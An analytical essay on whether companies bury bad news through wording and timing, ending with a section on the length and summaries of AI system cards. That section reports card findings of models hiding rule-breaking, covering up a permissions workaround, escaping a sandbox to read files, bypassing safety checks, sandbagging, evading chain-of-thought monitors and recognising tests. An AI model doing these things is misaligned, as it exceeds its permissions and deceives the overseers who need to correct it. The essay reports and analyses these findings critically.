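Cohen and colleagues used the SEC's download records to test whether investors had missed the changes or had noticed them but could not tell what they meant. When more investors downloaded this year's and last year's reports together, presumably to compare them, the share price reacted more strongly at once and the later effect was weaker. Investors also coped better when a passage pointed out the change with a phrase such as "compared to last year". A 10-K normally prints last year's figures beside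 this year's, but not last year's text. Few people seem to look at the text at all. Cohen and colleagues cite a finding that investors download a typical company's annual report only about 28 times from the SEC's site immediately after filing, although some read it elsewhere.

This is the strongest evidence that markets overlook published facts, because it covers almost every listed company and involves real money. It is weaker evidence about concealment, because Baxter's directors made their warning more serious instead of hiding it. Companies have a legal reason to add such warnings, since shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company left out. The effect remained after Cohen and colleagues controlled for the length of the reports and changes in that length, so extra pages alone do not explain it. If investors miss a warning that a company has strengthened in plain words, a company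 that wants to hide something may not need to write obscurely.

### Software that reads reports

Bloomfield's hypothesis is that prices don't reflect facts that are too hard to extract. The findings of *Lazy Prices* can fit this hypothesis, even though a computer can compare two annual reports in seconds and doing so could have earned investors several per cent a year. One of the paper's four similarity measures relied on the kind of comparison that Microsoft Word can do, but the software only marks what has changed. Someone still has to decide which changes matter. The average 10-K in the study had about 44,000 words, and the number of changes from year to year grew more than twelvefold over the period.

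Language models could take over some of that judgement. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, to summarise management discussions and earnings call transcripts. They measured padding, or "bloat", as the share of text the model removed. They reported that the summaries explained share price movements better than the originals did, and that loss-making companies produced more bloated documents. But a notice on the paper says the findings are preliminary and the researchers are re-evaluating their data, methods and conclusions. So neither the measure nor the results should count as evidence that companies pad their reports or that software can filter the padding out.

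*Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI Summarized Disclosures* (2025) is among the later studies that rely on the paper, citing it for the claim that bloated annual reports require effort from investors. Its own design doesn't depend on the bloat measure, however. It uses AI to summarise annual reports and examines all the questions that investors then put to management. Questions are useful to measure because, if a summary made the loss of the two customers easier to notice, more shareholders would probably ask about it.

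Even a fluent, accurate summary might not help readers notice the bad news. A model could shorten the page-94 sentence to "Performance was affected by changes in customer relationships," which is just as uninformative. It could also leave the sentence out, since one note among hundreds looks unimportant unless the reader already knows that the two customers mattered.

A model's summary also depends on which documents it receives. Kim and colleagues told their model to summarise each document without drawing on any other. A summary made that way could mention that Baxter's pumps might lead to substantial charges, but not that the word "substantial" was new. To find that, an investor would have to give the model both years' reports and ask what had changed.

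Companies can use the same software. The word lists that researchers use to score tone are freely available, so a cautious drafter can replace "loss" with a phrase that no list counts as negative. The truck-parts company's directors could also ask a language model to summarise their draft, then reword the note until the summary leaves out the two customers.

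## Whether bad news is released when few people are watching

The directors of the truck-parts company could leave the sentence about the two customers clear and publish it at an hour when few people are watching.

Timing works as a way to hide bad news only if people pay less attention at times managers can predict, and managers choose those times to release it. Either condition can hold without the other. If investors ignore Friday evenings but companies pick dates to suit the chief executive's diary, some bad news will go unnoticed by accident. Managers who wrongly believe that nobody is watching on Fridays will try to hide bad news and fail.

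### Share prices after Friday announcements

DellaVigna and Pollet (2009), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, tested the first claim on the quarterly results of US companies. They reasoned that investors have limited attention and that the coming weekend distracts them on Fridays. Their sample has 143,583 announcements from January 1995 to June 2006, of which only 8,166 came on a Friday. They left out earlier years because the databases often had the wrong day. Many entries gave the date the *Wall Street Journal* printed the results, so a Thursday announcement could look like a Friday one.

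They ranked announcements by earnings surprise, the gap between reported profit and analysts' forecasts, and compared how share prices moved after very good and very bad surprises. For announcements made from Monday to Thursday, shares with good surprises did about 5.8 percentage points better than those with bad ones by the end of the next trading day. This immediate response was about 15% weaker for Friday announcements. Prices then kept drifting in the same direction for months, and this later movement was about 70% larger after Friday announcements. Trading volume around Friday announcements was 8% lower.

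Suppose the truck-parts company's shares trade at $10 and the loss of the two customers should bring them down to $8. DellaVigna and Pollet estimated that about 40% of the total response comes late on other weekdays, and about 60% on Fridays. After a Tuesday announcement, the price would fall by $1.20 at once and by another $0.80 over the following months. After a Friday announcement, it would fall by $0.80 at once and $1.20 later. It ends at $8 either way, so a director who plans to keep the shares for years gains nothing from choosing Friday. One who wants to sell next week gains 40 cents a share. (In the data the eventual response was also somewhat larger on Fridays, which their model does not predict.)

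Some details fit the weekend-distraction explanation less well. Investors distracted by the weekend should catch up on Monday, but most of the extra drift came more than 30 trading days later. DellaVigna and Pollet suggest that investors may not realise they missed an announcement until something else makes them look at the company again. The weaker immediate response also came mostly from good news, although the extra drift was largest after the worst news. Managers with good results therefore had a clear reason to avoid Fridays, while those with bad results could be less sure that a Friday announcement would help them.

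An earlier version of the study, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2005), found that 40% of Friday announcements fell short of analysts' forecasts, compared with 27% to 29% on other weekdays. The odds of falling short were 76% higher on Fridays. Comparing each company's Friday announcements with its own announcements on other days reduced that figure to 37%, so part of the gap came from differences between companies.

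### Whether companies that announce on Fridays are different

Comparing Fridays with other days can mislead if different companies announce on them. This is selection bias, an error that arises when the groups being compared differ in some way besides the one under study. In a hypothetical case, investors in some companies react mildly to results on any day, investors in others react strongly on any day, and only the first group of companies announces on Fridays. Reactions would then be milder on Fridays even though the day itself has no effect.

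| Type of company | Announcements, Monday to Thursday | Announcements on Friday | Average price movement, any day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 80 | 20 | 3% |
| Lively | 80 | 0 | 5% |

In this example, no company would get a milder reaction by moving its announcement to a Friday. The average price movement is 3% on Fridays and 4% from Monday to Thursday only because the mix of companies differs. Companies whose share prices move more make half the announcements from Monday to Thursday, but a smaller share on Fridays. A researcher who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that investors react a quarter less on Fridays.

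Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, argue that something like this produced the Friday effect. They studied listed companies' announcements of earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and new share issues. The average market response to each kind was weaker on Fridays, as the inattention theory predicts.

They then compared Monday-to-Thursday announcements by companies that had announced on a Friday at least once with those by companies that never had. The response to the Friday companies was weaker on all four days, as it was for the quiet companies in the example. Weekend distraction can't explain this difference, because it doesn't affect announcements made earlier in the week. When the researchers left out the companies that never announced on Fridays, the response on Fridays was no different from the response on other days. Vedrashko,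 in a summary on a Harvard Law School site (2016), likens the original error to including women in a study of prostate cancer.

To address differences between companies, DellaVigna and Pollet repeated their tests on companies that made between 10% and 90% of their announcements on Fridays. In the 2005 version of their paper, the difference in the immediate response was no longer statistically significant in the simplest of these tests, but the stronger delayed response remained. They also argued that differences between companies were unlikely to produce a weaker response at first and a stronger one later. This is a fair point, since a company whose results matter little to investors should have a weak response at both stages. But according to the Tinbergen Institute's abstract of a talk by Michaely (2013), the Friday effect disappeared after adjustment for permanent differences between companies,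 and the lower Friday trading volume was also unrelated to earnings.

Later tests mostly favour the critics. *Strategic timing of earnings announcements?* analyses each company separately and finds that a company doesn't get a milder market reaction by switching away from its usual time. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, found no sign of Friday inattention in Australia, where companies have a continuous duty to disclose. However, they describe earnings as the one kind of US announcement for which the Friday effect remains after correcting for selection bias, so the dispute over earnings announcements, which DellaVigna and Pollet studied, is not fully settled.

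Doyle and Magilke (2009) studied companies that changed their announcement time, so each company could be compared with itself. Brandner, Theissen and Palan (2023) list this study among those in which both Friday and time-of-day effects disappear after adjusting for each company's characteristics.

Managers may try to hide bad news on Fridays even if investors are alert then. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016), the three critics of the Friday effect looked at the time of day as well as the day of the week. They found that companies announced their worst earnings news on Friday evenings, and that only those announcements fitted opportunistic behaviour by managers. Insiders then traded in the direction of the news, which is profitable only if the price has not yet fully adjusted. Companies also announced later on Friday evenings than on other evenings, were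 less likely to hold a conference call and were more likely to undertake major restructuring afterwards.

A busy schedule might explain why a company reports on a Friday, but it's a poorer explanation for reporting late on Friday evening, taking no questions and having insiders trade on the news. Share prices also drifted most after Friday evening announcements, so Michaely and colleagues leave some room for the possibility that investors really are slow to react at that hour.

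### Evenings, busy days and short notice

Share prices measure attention only indirectly. In *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015) looked instead at what journalists, analysts and investors did. They studied 120,165 quarterly announcements by US companies from 2000 to 2011, and kept only those whose date and time they could confirm in at least two databases.

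Managers can hide bad news by changing when they announce it only if the change doesn't itself arouse suspicion. deHaan and colleagues found that companies routinely make such changes. In any given year, 82% changed the weekday of their announcement at least once, and 26% switched between announcing before, during and after trading hours. Most of these changes probably had harmless causes, such as a clash with another meeting, so investors can't tell from a change alone whether a manager is hiding a loss.

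Managers also usually know the results before they set the date. The average company has draft accounts within five days of the quarter's end, according to a KPMG survey that deHaan and colleagues cite. In their own data, 88% of companies scheduled the announcement only after the quarter had ended, and the typical company did so two weeks in advance. Most could therefore have taken the news into account when choosing the date, but this doesn't prove that they did.

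They measured attention in four ways, adjusting for permanent differences between companies and for how good or bad the results were.

| Measure of attention | After trading hours | Busiest days for results, compared with quietest |
|---|---|---|
| News articles in the first 24 hours | 7% lower | 12% lower |
| Speed at which analysts update forecasts | 7% lower | 4% lower |
| Downloads of the company's announcement from the SEC | 19% lower | 30% lower |
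| Google searches for the company's share symbol | No change | 2% lower |

Attention was not lower on Fridays by any of the four measures, and downloads were higher. Only 7.6% of announcements came on a Friday, so each one competed with fewer others for attention. deHaan and colleagues also point out that many analysts and fund managers work long hours and weekends.

Companies nevertheless reported worse news at all three times. deHaan and colleagues describe earnings surprises as 70% worse after hours, 100% worse on the busiest days than on the quietest, and 190% worse on Fridays. These percentages are large because they are relative to a very small average surprise, a shortfall of 0.1% of the share price. For a $50 share, the average shortfall against forecast was 5 cents. It was 3.5 cents larger after hours, about 5 cents larger on the busiest days than on the quietest, and 9.5 cents larger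 on Fridays.

The same pattern appeared when companies changed when they announced news. The news tended to be worse when they moved to an evening, a busy day or a Friday, and better when they moved the other way, so managers may be showing off good news as well as hiding bad news. This conflicts with the research that Brandner and colleagues summarise. They also cite deHaan and colleagues as finding no Friday effect, but that finding applies only to attention, and the news on Fridays was clearly worse. deHaan and colleagues suggest that earlier results conflicted partly because of poor data, as databases disagreed about roughly 10% of announcement dates and up to 22% of times.

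Companies tend to release their worst news on Fridays, even though people are watching then. deHaan and colleagues conclude that managers either wrongly believe Fridays get less attention or choose them for some other reason. Investors seem to have noticed the pattern. When a company scheduled its results for a Friday, its shares fell by an average of 0.28% in the three days around the notice, before the results were out. This resembles the unravelling argument, in which readers treat an evasive choice as bad news in itself. Prices showed no such immediate fall when companies scheduled their results for an evening or a busy day, so managers may do better with these less suspicious times.

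A company can also give investors less time to prepare. deHaan and colleagues studied about 55,000 announcements for which they knew when the date had been scheduled. Companies that gave shorter notice tended to report worse results, and their announcements received less attention on two of the four measures: analysts updated their forecasts more slowly, and people downloaded fewer filings. *Time Will Tell* finds that companies that schedule their announcements later than expected go on to report worse news than those that schedule them earlier than expected. Anyone can see the chosen date weeks ahead, but share prices do not reflect what it implies until the results come out.

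Some of this could happen without any intent to hide bad news. A bad quarter can take longer to account for, because the company may have to calculate a write-down and satisfy its auditors, and a finance department that finishes late can't give much notice of the announcement. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for the number of days between the end of the quarter and the announcement, which partly addresses this. An evening release also gives everyone a night to read the results before trading starts, and a careful board might want that more when the news is bad. It's harder to find a good reason for choosing a day when hundreds of other companies are reporting.

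Managers may benefit from quiet timing in ways other than a higher share price. deHaan and colleagues cite research in which chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after poor performance when the press covered the company more heavily. A sudden fall in the share price also makes a shareholder lawsuit more likely. Since newswires charge the same fee at any hour, managers may think it worth changing the time of an announcement even if the chance of escaping notice is small.

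### Drug alerts on Fridays

A share price that is wrong for a few months costs some investors money, but if a doctor misses a drug warning, a patient may suffer an avoidable side effect. In *The Friday Effect*, Diestre, Barber and Santaló (2020) studied the safety alerts that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues when it learns of new side effects. The FDA, not the drug company, controls the release date.

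*The Friday Effect* studied 441 drug safety alerts issued from 1999 to 2016, according to a news report, *Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly* (2022). Friday was the most common day for them. The study found that people shared Friday alerts 34% less on social media than alerts from other days. Depending on the estimate, 23% to 66% fewer news articles mentioned Friday alerts, and they were 12% to 51% less likely to get any news coverage. Professional investors seem to cope with news released on Fridays, but a warning that has to reach doctors and patients spreads less well on that day.

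The researchers then used the FDA's database of reported side effects to track what happened after each alert. If doctors and patients hear about a danger, they should use the drug less, and reports should fall. Diestre and colleagues estimate that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would have cut all side effects from the drug by 9% to 12%, serious complications by 6% to 15% and deaths by 22% to 36%. Diestre said in the news report that the FDA should hold a Friday alert until the following week, because the extra attention would more than make up for the delay.

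The database counts reported side effects, which may not match the number that occurred, but this probably did not produce the result. Publicity about a danger should prompt more people to report it, which would make the well-publicised weekday alerts look less effective. Selection bias is a more serious worry. If the FDA tended to issue its less important warnings on Fridays, those warnings would have received less coverage and changed fewer prescriptions on any day. The estimate for deaths also looks surprisingly large compared with the one for serious complications, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

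Companies that had lobbied the FDA were 49% to 56% more likely to have their alerts released on a Friday. This could mean that companies influence the date even though they don't set it. It could also mean that large companies lobby more and negotiate longer over the wording, so officials finish at the end of the week. The link is a good reason to ask the FDA how it chooses its dates, but it isn't evidence that anyone asked for a Friday.

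### Data breaches and product recalls

A company that discovers a theft of customers' data has more control over timing, because it must disclose the breach but can choose the day within the legal deadline. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, examined how share price responses to these announcements varied with the amount of other news competing for coverage that day, which they call news pressure.

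On a day with average news pressure, the median company lost an estimated $347 million in market value. When news pressure was one standard deviation higher, the median loss was $85 million, about three quarters less. This supports the claim that markets react less to bad news when attention is elsewhere, but the eventual loss may not be smaller. In DellaVigna and Pollet's data, prices that had reacted weakly at first caught up later.

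A milder reaction on busy days doesn't show that companies chose those days, because a breach announced at random will sometimes coincide with an election or a disaster. The press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, *Firms Time Announcements of Data Breaches to Bury the Bad News* (2022), nevertheless states that companies time their announcements intentionally. The best support for this is that strategic timing appears to be most common for severe breaches and for those involving health data, financial data or login details, according to a report on the study, *Firms time announcements of data breaches to bury the bad news* (2022). If companies ignored the news when choosing a date, there would be no obvious reason for severe breaches to be announced on busy days more often than others.

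The same pattern makes selection bias a weaker objection than it was for Friday earnings. If companies save disclosures of severe breaches for busy days, disclosures on those days should be followed by larger falls in company value, but the falls were smaller. Competing news may therefore reduce these losses by more than the estimate implies.

A car maker that finds a defect can also delay its recall until a rival has announced one. Mukherjee and colleagues studied product recalls that cluster after a rival's. Each manufacturer has some control over its own date but none over the rival's, so the tactic depends on being ready to announce soon after the rival does. Suppose a competitor of the truck-parts company recalls a brake part on Monday. If the truck-parts company recalls a faulty steering joint on Wednesday, newspapers may cover both in one story about the industry, with the competitor's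 name in the headline.

Recalls could also cluster because two manufacturers bought the same bad component, or because the first recall made others test their own parts. A researcher can partly separate these explanations by looking at the defects. A shared supplier might explain a second brake recall two days after the first, but not the steering-joint recall. If the company had known about the joint for weeks and done nothing until Monday, that would be stronger evidence that it had timed the recall.

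### What direct evidence of intent looks like

On 11 September 2001, soon after hijacked planes hit the World Trade Center, Jo Moore, a political adviser in the British government, emailed colleagues in her department that it was "now a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". She suggested an announcement about councillors' expenses. Someone leaked the email to the press the following month.

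Moore's email shows her intent without any statistical analysis. She wrote it before the release, gave the reason for the timing and named an item that might benefit from it. The email would show what she intended even if the announcement about councillors' expenses had never come out, or if newspapers would have ignored it on a quiet day too. Studies of timing can't show intent for a single company, and neither can readability or tone scores. deHaan accepts this in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business: "Obviously we can't know what a firm's intention was in any specific case."

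Such evidence is rare because the people who have it also have the most to lose from its release. Moore's email became public only through a leak, and it concerns a government department, so it doesn't show how often companies do the same. Surveys cover more people. In one that deHaan and colleagues cite, by Chen and Mohan (1994), more than a third of respondents said they would change the date of an earnings announcement depending on what the news was. That doesn't necessarily mean they would hide bad news, since managers who announce bad news early would have given the same answer. Other research that deHaan and colleagues cite found that some managers do this, partly to reduce the risk of lawsuits.

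A regulator can reduce the need to prove intent by giving companies less choice over when to publish. Foerderer and Schuetz recommend that lawmakers cut the deadline for announcing a data breach from 30 days to three, which would usually force a company to publish regardless of what else is in the news. A company with a month can wait for an election or a royal wedding, and only an email like Moore's would show that it had waited on purpose.

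## Whether long AI system cards bury bad news

A system card usually comes out alongside the model, so people can start using the model long before anyone has finished reading the card. A developer that has reported every bad result somewhere in 200 pages can also truthfully deny hiding any of them. But a card may be long simply because the developer ran many tests. There is little evidence that could distinguish between these explanations, and most of it comes from the cards of one company, Anthropic.

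### How long the cards are

Bloggers, journalists and archivists have reported the length of five of Anthropic's cards. The figures come from dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, ypyl's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) for Mythos Preview, allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* for Opus 4.7, and Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* for Fable 5. The contents list in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 runs to page 210, so that card is at least 210 pages long.

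| Card | Published | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 244 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 319 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | At least 210 |

The Fable 5 card would take more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page without page numbers. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine developers, lists the OpenAI card at 28,000 words. That is longer than the median 10-K in Li's sample, but would fill only about 70 pages at 400 words a page.

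If developers lengthened their cards to hide bad news, the cards should get longer as the news gets worse. Anthropic's last two cards in the table don't fit this pattern. Both cover alignment, which is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer intended. Anthropic rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. It gave Fable 5.1 a worse rating, low, but the card for Fable 5.1 seems to be about a third shorter.

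A card's length seems to depend more on the developer's habits than on a wish to hide bad news. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have reasons to play down bad news, yet their cards differ greatly in length. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, likened Anthropic's to doorstops and called OpenAI's shorter one stingy. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he contrasted Google's brief overview of Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150 pages and noted that both companies had held back some results, so a long card isn't necessarily complete.

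The tables of contents of two Anthropic system cards give a rough idea of what fills the pages. The first, *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, came out in April. The second came out in September and covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards.

| Subject | Pages, April card | Pages, September card |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks covered by Anthropic's safety policy | 31 | 31 |
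| Hacking | 7 | 14 |
| Alignment | 91 | 49 |
| Harmful requests, bias and the safety of AI agents | 17 | 31 |
| Whether the model has experiences that matter morally | 39 | 27 |
| Capabilities | 15 | 40 |
| Staff impressions of the model | 20 | 0 |
| Introduction, contents and other material | 25 | 18 |

The number of pages on alignment fell by almost half, although Anthropic's view of alignment risk had got worse. A company trying to bury its alignment problems in text would more likely have added pages. But Anthropic also published a separate risk document around the time of each card, so the page counts leave out part of what it wrote about risk. The pages on capabilities, which are mostly good news, grew from 15 to 40, but they come near the end of the September card, so readers can reach the safety results without going through them.

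### The chapter on hacking

The chapter on hacking is the shortest in the April card, apart from the introduction. Anthropic wrote that it was withholding Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, yet the chapter runs only from page 47 to page 53. The staff impressions take up nearly three times as much space, including about two pages on how the model responds when someone keeps sending it "hi".

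However, a seven-page card is too short for its length to hide bad news. A fairer complaint is that Anthropic made a serious claim and gave readers of the card little evidence for it. The company described the hacking results more fully in a technical blog post published with the release, so anyone who read only the card would have missed those details.

It's also unclear whether the claim was bad news for Anthropic. The truck-parts company gains nothing by announcing that two customers have left, but an AI developer that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises the model's capability. Ars Technica reported the claim with some suspicion, describing the model as "supposedly" that good. Findings with no such advantage, such as a model breaking rules and concealing it, are a better test of whether developers bury bad news.

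Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 is a better candidate for buried bad news. Its abstract calls the model "broadly well-aligned", but the example of deception that dave.engineer found most concerning is on pages 75 to 80, halfway through the card. People who read only the abstract would have missed this evidence against Anthropic's verdict. However, dave.engineer's blog post came out on the day of the release, so the example's placement didn't hide it from a determined reader for long.

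### Outside readers

Other outsiders have picked out unwelcome results from long cards. ypyl summarised the 212-page Opus 4.6 card in a handful of points, including that the model's drive to win had led it to collude on prices and make false claims, and that it had become better at concealing sabotage. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post, describes the April card as too long to present in full, then quotes its passage on reckless actions by the model.

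News outlets quickly noticed the most awkward finding about Astra. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI reported that monitoring this chain of thought for signs of bad behaviour had become harder. Gonzales (2026) covered the finding in *GPT-6 Astra*, published on the technology site eWeek one day after the release. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, written for ordinary phone users, put it in the line under the headline.

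The best argument for long cards is that these writers could report the results only because the developers had published them. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz disputes one of Anthropic's interpretations using results from the card. He couldn't have done that with a 20-page summary of conclusions. If a developer gets worse headlines for publishing 200 pages than its rival gets for 20, it also has a reason to publish less next time.

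A few careful readers of a system card protect everyone else less than careful investors do in a stock market, where their trades can correct the price for all investors. A hospital that buys access to an AI model gets no discount when a few bloggers notice bad news deep in the system card. It benefits only if someone there reads the blogs, or if the publicity leads the developer to change the model.

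The number of cards also makes careful reading harder. In his review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz says these reports have become so frequent that he concentrates on what has changed. Looking for changes is useful, because Cohen and colleagues found that investors missed changes of wording in annual reports. Mowshowitz also advises confused readers to ask Fable, Opus or Sol. Fable and Opus are Anthropic's own models, so readers who ask them would be relying on the company's product to explain its disclosure.

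### Nine unwelcome findings

Readers with little time will probably read only the opening summary, so it matters which findings a developer puts there. The table lists three unwelcome findings from each of three cards, leaving out results that also make the model look powerful, such as skill at hacking. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that a model is not supposed to leave.

| Card | Finding | Main location | In the opening summary? |
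|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Models sometimes broke clear rules and, more rarely, seemed to hide it | Page 15 | No |
| Mythos Preview | Late in testing, Anthropic found oversights that could have made it underestimate the model | Page 15 | No |
| Mythos Preview | Alignment risk was higher than for earlier models | Pages 14 and 19 | No |
| Fable 5.1 | Alignment risk rose from "very low" to "low" | Pages 42–43 | Yes, page 2 |
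| Fable 5.1 | The model used a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it | Page 96 | Yes, page 4 |
| Fable 5.1 | The model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models | Page 123 | Yes, page 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI can learn less from the model's chain of thought | Overview, point 5 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | When told to, the model could do badly on tests undetected and sometimes evade monitors during sabotage | Overview, point 5 | Yes |
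| GPT-6 Astra | The model may recognise tests, which makes good alignment results less reliable | Alignment section | Mentioned but not explained, point 3 |

In the April abstract, which is three short paragraphs long, Anthropic mentions a wide-ranging alignment assessment but not its result. After six pages of contents, the text resumes on page 10, where Anthropic calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it has trained but adds that the model's rare misaligned actions "can be very concerning". By page 15, a reader would have come across all three findings, and would also have read that Anthropic found it "alarming" that the world seemed on track to build superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms.

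Anthropic also chose blunt headings. The contents list includes a section called "Instances of covering up wrongdoing" and, within it, a part on page 127 called "Covering up a permissions workaround". A company that wanted readers to miss the episode would have chosen less explicit headings. So the April findings were missing from the most prominent page, but they weren't hard to find or understand.

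By late May Anthropic was using a longer executive summary, as in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. On page 3, its June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reported that the model had got worse in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The September summary is four pages long. Anthropic could therefore have put the alignment findings in a longer summary in April as well. But the Opus 4.5 card had also opened with an abstract, so the company was most likely following its usual format when it left them out.

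OpenAI opens the Astra card with seven numbered points. Five have headings about improvements or precautions, and the first announces that the model has reached the company's Critical level for hacking ability. Point 4 presents monitoring as an extra layer of protection. OpenAI does not explain until point 5 that models like Astra could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, although it notes that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to try. A reader who stopped after point 4 would probably trust the monitoring more than OpenAI does.

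Point 3 includes the good news that Astra is better aligned than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It ends by directing readers to the alignment section for "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness", a phrase few outsiders will understand. OpenAI also published the seven points as a separate post, the *Safety Overview*, where point 3 lacks that final sentence. The sentence may be missing because the post has no alignment section to point to, or because OpenAI added it to the card later. People who read only the shorter version got the good news without the warning.

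### What a summary leaves out

The findings chosen from the two September cards lean towards those the developers themselves summarised. The table therefore shows that both companies put serious findings near the front, but not whether they left others out. To look for omissions, a reader has to check each result in the body of a card against the summary.

One omission from the Fable 5.1 summary concerns biological weapons. On page 2 Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Pages 20 and 21 describe an exercise to test whether biologists using the model could match leading specialists. Five biologists, each working with someone skilled in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

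The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed with the exercise's organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

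Anthropic had reasons to leave this exercise out of the summary. Only five teams took part, the task was defensive, and no expert in Anthropic's other tests rated the model as equal to a world-leading specialist. But the exercise is evidence against the more reassuring part of the summary's judgement, and it doesn't appear until page 20.

The summary's other omission is an increase in the stated catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons. In April, Anthropic put that risk, after safeguards, at "very low but not negligible". Page 15 of the September card puts it at "low, but still not negligible". The summary does report the same change from "very low" to "low" for alignment risk.

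Anthropic may have changed its rating of weapons risk before September, in an earlier document such as its August risk report. The models also went to different users, since only selected partners had Mythos Preview while Fable 5.1 is on general release. But the September card doesn't mention the change where it gives the rating. A reader would have to compare two documents to notice that a word was different, as with Baxter's warning about its infusion pumps.

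On at least one point, the summary is more worrying than the body. In the summary, on page 2, Anthropic says outright that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. On page 15, it says that it's hard to be fully confident about this and that, as a precaution, it treats such models as having the ability.

Three cards can't show how often developers leave bad results out of their summaries, whether they do it on purpose, or whether readers were misled. To test whether readers are misled, a researcher would need an experiment like Rennekamp's, in which some people read the summary, others read the fuller account, and both groups judge how dangerous the model is.

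### "Low rather than very low"

Readers can learn little from a finding even when it is in the summary. In September Anthropic wrote, "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low". The clause has 14 words, and only "catastrophic" is complex, so it scores about 8.5 on the Fog index, nearly as easy as the plain sentence about the truck-parts company's two customers.

The word "low" means little to a reader who doesn't know the scale. Anthropic gives no probabilities for its labels in the summary, so "low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. Some readers will also find the word comforting, although Anthropic was reporting that its assessment had got worse.

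The next sentence, which gives the reason, is much harder to read, with a score of about 20. In it, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". The sentence leaves out what the models did, and it sounds as if the disclosures, rather than the incidents, caused the uncertainty. Anthropic could have written, "We are less sure than before about the risk, because of what our models did in recent security tests." That scores about 10, although it still leaves out what happened.

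Such scores can miss what makes a sentence hard to read. OpenAI reports bad news in one heading, "GPT-6 Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", and good news in another, "GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than its predecessors". Each has nine words, two of them complex, so both score 12.5. But the first is harder for most people because they have never seen the word "monitorability".

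Anthropic's risk labels can also stay the same while the risk changes. In April it rated the alignment risk of Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In June it used almost the same words for Claude Sonnet 5 in its *System Card* (2026), this time comparing it with earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic reported both increases, but readers can't tell how large they were or how close to "low" they came.

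Some of the other bad news in the September summary comes with reassurance. Anthropic rates the sandbox incident as low severity and adds that it is reporting it "for transparency". It also reports that the model sometimes worked around safety checks, or started other AI agents with permission checks turned off, in less than 0.01% of monitored responses. Even a rate that low could mean many cases. If Anthropic had monitored 100 million responses, there could have been nearly 10,000. The summary doesn't include the total number of monitored responses, so readers can't work out how many cases there were.

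### Corrections after release

People who read a card on release day may get a more favourable account than those who read it later. OpenAI revised the Astra card on 9 September, six days after publishing it and five days after eWeek's article appeared. The revised card included more about the limits of OpenAI's alignment tests, including that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI also removed a chart to reduce confusion and added examples of the model reasoning about how to satisfy its graders.

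Anthropic made a similar correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate document about Mythos Preview. Three days after publication, the company clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. The same revision added page numbers, so readers could now cite passages by page.

In November 2025 Anthropic also corrected the Opus 4.5 card on how it had prepared the model for ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles used to test reasoning. The card had stated that Anthropic trained the model only on the public training puzzles, but it had also used the public test puzzles. (The reported scores came from a different set of puzzles, which Anthropic had not used in training.)

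All three corrections made the developer's claims less flattering, although many others only fixed typos or labels. Both companies list their corrections with dates at the front of the document, which suggests they aren't trying to hide them. But a journalist who has already written about a card has little reason to open it again a week later.

### Studying more cards

Free Systems takes a broader approach, covering how developers test their models and what they disclose, as well as how much they write. It turned 28 model cards into trading cards so that people can compare models, assess the safety evidence and find gaps in what developers report. Nine of the 28 are from OpenAI, seven are from Anthropic and 12 are from seven other developers. But a test that a developer never ran is different from a buried result, because there is no finding to hide.

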